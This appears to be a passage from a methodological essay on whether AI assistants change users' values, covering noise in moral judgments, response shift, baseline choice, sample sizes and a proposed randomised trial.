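Language may be converging too. In a 2025 review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani argue that language models risk standardising how people write and reason. Speech is better evidence of a change in people than writing is, because an essay that sounds like ChatGPT may have been written by it. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues studied recordings of academic talks and podcasts, and found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such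 as "delve", became more common after its release. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts written with a model's help, but this is less likely in a podcast conversation.

In a 2026 paper in *AI & Society*, Selcen Ozturkcan and colleagues make the bolder claim that people who often deal with customer service robots will adopt habits that the machines can process easily and lose some of their quirks. They call this result "robotoid humanness". The University of Birmingham publicised the paper as research suggesting that such contact can make people act more like robots. However, the paper is entirely theoretical and the researchers tested nobody, as Nield (2026) points out in *Interacting With AI Might Make You Act 'More Robot-Like', Researchers Warn*. The evidence on vocabulary supports the paper's hypothesis weakly at most.

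People usually remain the same person when their wording changes, as when they pick up words from colleagues or television. Someone who moves from Glasgow to London may lose her accent but keep all her convictions. Evidence about which traits people consider central to the self suggests that starting to say "delve" would matter far less to who someone is than becoming less kind.

Changes in the words people use to judge one another are more serious. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, the assistant called users' partners and relatives "toxic", "narcissistic" and "gaslighting". Suppose Ruth used to call her brother difficult, and learns from her assistant to call him toxic. People generally put up with a difficult brother, but many think they should cut off a toxic one. If Ruth also starts to apply the word to her friends and colleagues, her values have changed, because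 she has a new standard for how much to tolerate from other people.

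## What evidence would tell the two views apart

If Ruth has a new standard for how much to tolerate from other people, she should apply it to people she has never discussed with the assistant, and keep applying it after she stops using the assistant. If she has only picked up the word "toxic", she will probably still invite her brother for Christmas. Researchers could test predictions like these in groups of users. The table lists six tests, each comparing people randomly assigned to use an assistant for some time with people assigned not to use one.

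| Test | Stability view predicts | Shaping view predicts | Result that fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups get the same facts, one by conversation and one by reading | Both end up wanting the same things | Those who had the conversations want something different | A difference, if conversation made the facts clearer or more believable |
| Costs and convenience are equal for both groups | Their choices become alike | Their choices still differ | A difference due to a skill that nobody measured |
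| Users lose the system, and researchers follow them up | They return to their old wants once the habit fades | Part of the change remains | A slow and partial return |
| Researchers look at choices in areas the system never touched | No change | A changed value shows there too | No change, since one new liking need not spread |
| Choices carry a real cost | Users give up no more for the new option than others do | Users give up more money or time for it | Users pay more because they have a false belief about the option |
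| People learn how the system influenced them and say whether they endorse the result | They drop the new want | They keep it | They keep it and call it a taste they always had |

Both sides can explain away almost any single result. If Ruth still doesn't want to run a department six months after losing the assistant, a defender of stability can reply that she still believes what it told her about the hours. To rule that out, researchers would have to find out what she believes, correct whatever is false and ask her again. The stability view would be hard to defend if users with the same information, costs and skills as everyone else still wanted something different months later, gave up money for it, and also chose differently in matters they had never discussed with the assistant.

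The weak shaping view is harder to refute because it requires only that some systems sometimes change some people. A trial that finds nothing may have tested the wrong system on the wrong people. But if year-long trials of companion chatbots with teenagers found no difference, and were large enough to rule out all but a tiny one, the view would hardly matter even if it were true.

Many striking results fit both views. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which 944 people were randomly assigned to talk to either a chatbot or a human stranger for five minutes about a recent emotional experience. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. That looks like a new preference, but talking to the chatbot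 also considerably raised people's opinion of how much emotional support an AI can give. Someone who wants comfort exactly as much as before, and now thinks a chatbot is good at providing it, has changed only an instrumental preference.

Shi and colleagues also analysed the month-long ChatGPT trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which people's preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. The same two explanations could explain this shift.

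Researchers have come close to running some of the tests in the table. The fixed text that Rahman and colleagues gave their control group is a good model for the test with equal facts. But it only restated considerations already in the dilemma, while the live chatbots could raise others, so the two groups may not have had the same information. The punishment ratings in Teng and colleagues' experiment were close to a test of whether a change spreads, but only 47 people remained at the follow-up, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

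### Noise that looks like change

People give different answers to the same moral question even when nobody has tried to influence them. *Moral Change or Noise?*, a paper by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, measured how often this happens. Participants decided which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the number of children, the years on the waiting list and any violent crimes. Participants made 60 comparisons in each of up to five sessions, spread over as much as two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them hard to recognise. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three sessions and passed all the attention checks.

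People departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features favoured different patients. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier and much smaller study with ten sessions, also found that people's answers on kidney allocation were unstable.

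This matters for any study that simply compares answers before and after. If a woman departs from her usual answer 10% of the time at random, her answers on two occasions will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Nearly one in five people like her would seem to have changed their minds after a month with an assistant that had no effect on them. A control group solves much of the problem, because its members' answers vary just as much, but it can't show which users really changed.

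Not all of the instability in the kidney study was noise. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session and checked how often the models agreed. If people's views had been fixed and their answers had varied only at random, models from sessions a week apart would have agreed as often as models from sessions a day apart. Instead, agreement fell slightly as the gap grew (a correlation of −0.12). Among the 153 people least stable on both measures, models trained on one session also predicted later answers worse as time passed, in three cases out of four. The researchers report that the weights these people gave to the features also shifted strongly, but this is weaker evidence because the measure adds up the changes between sessions, so it can only rise, even if the weights just move back and forth.

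Other participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been getting tired. Their choices would look the same either way, so the researchers recommend asking people for their reasons as well.

Noise can also produce a one-way pattern that looks like influence. In a common experiment, people rate some items, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. They usually like the chosen item more than before and the rejected one less. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated this experiment with people whose tastes never changed, and the pattern still appeared. Suppose Ruth rates two jobs at 7 out of 10, though her real liking is 6.6 for one and 7.4 for the other. She will probably choose the one she likes more, and that job is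 also more likely to come out ahead when she rates them again, even if her liking for both stays the same.

Researchers could easily make the same mistake with assistants. Suppose people who followed an assistant's advice to stay in their jobs later like those jobs more than people who ignored it. The people who stayed probably already liked their jobs more. To avoid this error, researchers have to compare everyone who got the assistant, whether or not they took its advice, with everyone who didn't get it.

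### People who reinterpret the scale

A person's rating can also change because she starts using the scale differently. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, give the example of a man who rates his back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain he can imagine. Then he has renal colic, which is much worse than anything he had imagined, and he now rates the same back pain at 3. They also describe a 1979 study in which people rated themselves as more dogmatic after a course meant to make them less so, though they said in interviews that the course was beneficial. The researchers' explanation was that the participants had changed their standards for judging dogmatism.

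Ruth might rate her ambition at 6 in September and at 4 in March because the assistant has told her about people who work eighty hours a week for a promotion. She would still want the headship as much as before, but no longer think that this makes her ambitious. A change in her standard could also hide a real loss of ambition.

One remedy is to ask her in March, right after the new rating, how ambitious she was in September by the standards she uses now. If she says 4, only her use of the scale has changed. But this relies on memory, and Vanier and colleagues point out that people partly reconstruct their past from how they feel now and from whether they expect to have changed. Someone who is sure that software can't affect her would tend to remember no difference. Having her rate the same three fictional teachers in September and March may work better. If her ratings of their ambition have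 also dropped two points, her use of the scale has changed.

Medical researchers also worry that an illness can change how much different parts of life matter to a patient, and so distort her ratings of her quality of life. In research on assistants, a change in what matters to someone is the effect researchers are looking for, so a statistical correction that removed every kind of response shift would remove it too.

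Researchers could mistake a change in a questionnaire's wording for a change in people's values. Average scores on the three parts of the values questionnaire that Rahman and colleagues used differed by as much as 0.37 points on a six-point scale. The effect of talking to a chatbot was about the same size, at 0.31 to 0.43 points. Rahman and colleagues varied the order of the parts, so the wording can't explain their result, but it could explain a similar result in a study that gave everybody the parts in the same order.

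### What to compare the change with

Most of the large gap in Shi and colleagues' experiments arose because people who had talked to a stranger shifted towards preferring humans. About two thirds of the participants already preferred to talk to an AI before the conversation, and among those who then talked to one, the share rose only slightly, to 70%.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a formula for measuring how far a system has moved someone:

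$$\Delta(t) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

Here θₜ stands for her preferences at time t, which they keep separate from her beliefs. π is what the system does, and π₀ is a baseline, such as a system that intervenes as little as possible. 𝔼 averages over possible outcomes, and d is the distance between the two averages. They would limit both the distance at any one time and its sum over a whole period.

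Suppose Ruth's ambition would have fallen from 7 to 6 over the winter without the assistant, but falls to 4 with it. She has lost three points by March, but the divergence is only two because she would have lost one anyway. If the divergence grew evenly over four measurements (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2), it adds up to 5. An assistant limited to a divergence of 1 at any one time and 4 in total would have broken both limits.

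Kanwal and Tran intend the formula's limit on each step to restrict how fast a person changes, but as they write it, it restricts the size of the gap, so a system could use up the whole allowance in a day. The formula also compares averages, so if an assistant was equally likely to make Ruth much more or much less ambitious, the measured divergence could be zero. That would count as influence under the definition in Carroll and colleagues' model of Bob, which compares the whole range of possible paths.

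A bigger difficulty is that nobody can observe the baseline path. Researchers could try to predict it from Ruth's earlier answers, but the prediction would be very rough. Among people in their twenties, values scores four years apart have a correlation of about 0.7, so a forecast from the earlier score typically misses by about 0.7 standard deviations. That error is larger than nearly every effect in this field. A randomised control group gives a much better estimate, but only of the average path. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that preferences are hidden too, and suggest comparing the actions those preferences would lead to in a fixed situation. That brings back the problem that different wants can produce the same action.

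Researchers also have to choose a baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. For Ruth it could be no adviser at all, a book about school management, or her sister, who might have talked her out of the headship. The choice can determine which view the results support. The looser stability view holds that assistants change people no more than a talkative colleague would, and only a comparison with a colleague can test that.

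### How slow drift escapes a short trial

Small effects need very large trials. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, gives a rule for the number of people in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

Here d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. With this many people, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% threshold. (The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the 80%.) An effect of 0.2 needs 400 people per group. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact figure of 393. An effect of 0.02 is ten times smaller and needs a hundred times as many people, or 40,000 per group.

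Suppose an assistant shifts some value by 0.02 standard deviations a month and the shifts keep adding up.

| Months of use | Total shift | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 4,444 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 1,111 |
| 12 | 0.24 | 278 |

A one-month trial with 400 people per group would have about a 6% chance of finding this drift, barely more than its 5% chance of a false alarm. A much smaller trial would probably find it if it lasted a year.

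A drift of 0.02 a month would be hard to detect in a trial, but it is fast compared with how people's values usually change. Universalism, the fastest-changing value in the Dutch panel, took a year to move that far.

But the shifts might not keep adding up. If half of the accumulated change faded each month, the total would level off at 0.04, and a trial would need 10,000 people per group however long it lasted. The six-month trial of alternative feeds found no sign of an effect that builds up. Researchers have to measure the same people several times to tell whether the change accumulates or fades, because a single measurement at the end could fit either.

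### Changes that spread through a whole society

Even a very long trial of individuals misses changes that reach both groups, as the feed trials do. Suppose AI changes how people talk about work, which lowers everyone's ambition by 0.2 standard deviations, and using an assistant lowers it by another 0.05. The trial would find an effect of 0.05, although its users' ambition had fallen by 0.25.

To detect the rest, researchers need to compare whole communities that get the technology at different times, as American colleges did with Facebook. An education authority could give an assistant to a randomly chosen half of its schools this year and to the other half next year. Suppose pupils' average rating of achievement falls from 4.2 to 3.9 in the early schools and from 4.3 to 4.2 in the late ones. The estimated effect is a fall of 0.2, which is the early schools' fall of 0.3 minus the late schools'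 fall of 0.1. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. The comparison also ends after a year, when the late schools get the assistant too.

Such studies need more people because pupils at the same school resemble each other. Naqvi and colleagues give the standard correction, which multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of pupils per school and ICC is the share of the variation that lies between schools. With 200 pupils per school and an ICC of 0.05, the 278 people per group in the last row of the table become about 3,000, or roughly 15 schools per group.

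School bans offer a similar comparison in reverse, but schools that choose to ban AI may have stricter teachers or more worried parents. Pupils can also still use AI at home, so a ban mostly tests the effects of using it in school. *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health*, a study in Bradford, similarly concludes that the causal effects of social media are hard to estimate and that policies restricting access for under-16s need experimental trials.

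Long-running panel surveys can't isolate a cause as precisely, but some began before AI assistants existed, so they could show when a society's average values started to change and whether they changed first among the groups that adopted assistants earliest. These surveys would be more useful if they also included questions about particular wants, such as whether people would like to be in charge of something. Researchers have to add those questions soon because they can't collect this year's answers later.

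### A study that researchers could run

Researchers could recruit 2,000 working adults who each expect to make a career decision within a year and don't yet ask an AI for personal advice, and randomly assign them to four groups of 500. For a year, the assistant group would spend fifteen minutes a week discussing their plans with an ordinary chatbot that has no instructions to push them in any direction. Each person in the reading group would get a written summary of the facts that came up in the conversations of someone with a similar decision. The advice group would exchange messages with trained human advisers for fifteen minutes a week, and the fourth group would carry on as usual. The human advice would take 6,500 hours and cost £130,000 at £20 an hour.

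Everyone fills in the questionnaires twice before the study starts, a month apart, to show how much their answers vary without it. They then repeat them every three months. The questions cover general values, beliefs about the job, and basic preferences, such as how much someone would like to run a team if the pay and hours stayed the same. Participants also rate a few fictional people, to show any change in how they use the scale. At the end of the year, they choose between £50 and a place on a management course. Everyone also decides how much of a £20 bonus to give to charity, which the chatbot and the advisers never discuss.

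The researchers then take away the assistant group's chatbot and the advice group's advisers, and question everyone again three and six months later. After the six-month questions, they show the members of the assistant group what the chatbot told them, correct any errors, and ask whether they are happy with how they have changed. This step has to come last because defending a change can strengthen it.

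If 40% of participants drop out, 300 remain in each group, enough to detect a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations. Researchers should publish beforehand what they will count as evidence for each view. If the assistant group still wants different things from the reading group after six months without the chatbot, but has the same beliefs and skills, that counts heavily against the strict stability view. The result is still consistent with the looser view if the advice group has changed just as much. If all four groups end up alike, the shaping view could still be true, because the trial could rule out only average differences larger than about 0.16 standard deviations.

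Averages can hide changes in opposite directions, so researchers should also check whether individual changes vary more in the assistant group than in the other three groups. Ordinary noise should be about the same in all four.

The study has some unavoidable weaknesses. People who agree to go a year without asking an AI for personal advice may be unusual, and some of them will ask one anyway. The chatbot's developer might replace the model halfway through. The participants are adults, so the results might not apply to teenagers. The study also can't detect changes that affect all four groups.

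Long follow-ups are feasible. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed up in August 2025 with participants from its five-week experiment on social and emotional uses of AI, which ran in the summer of 2024. Its main outcome was problematic AI use, and it also asked about loneliness, connection with others and dependence on AI. Researchers starting a month-long trial now could give participants a values questionnaire on the first day and again a year later.
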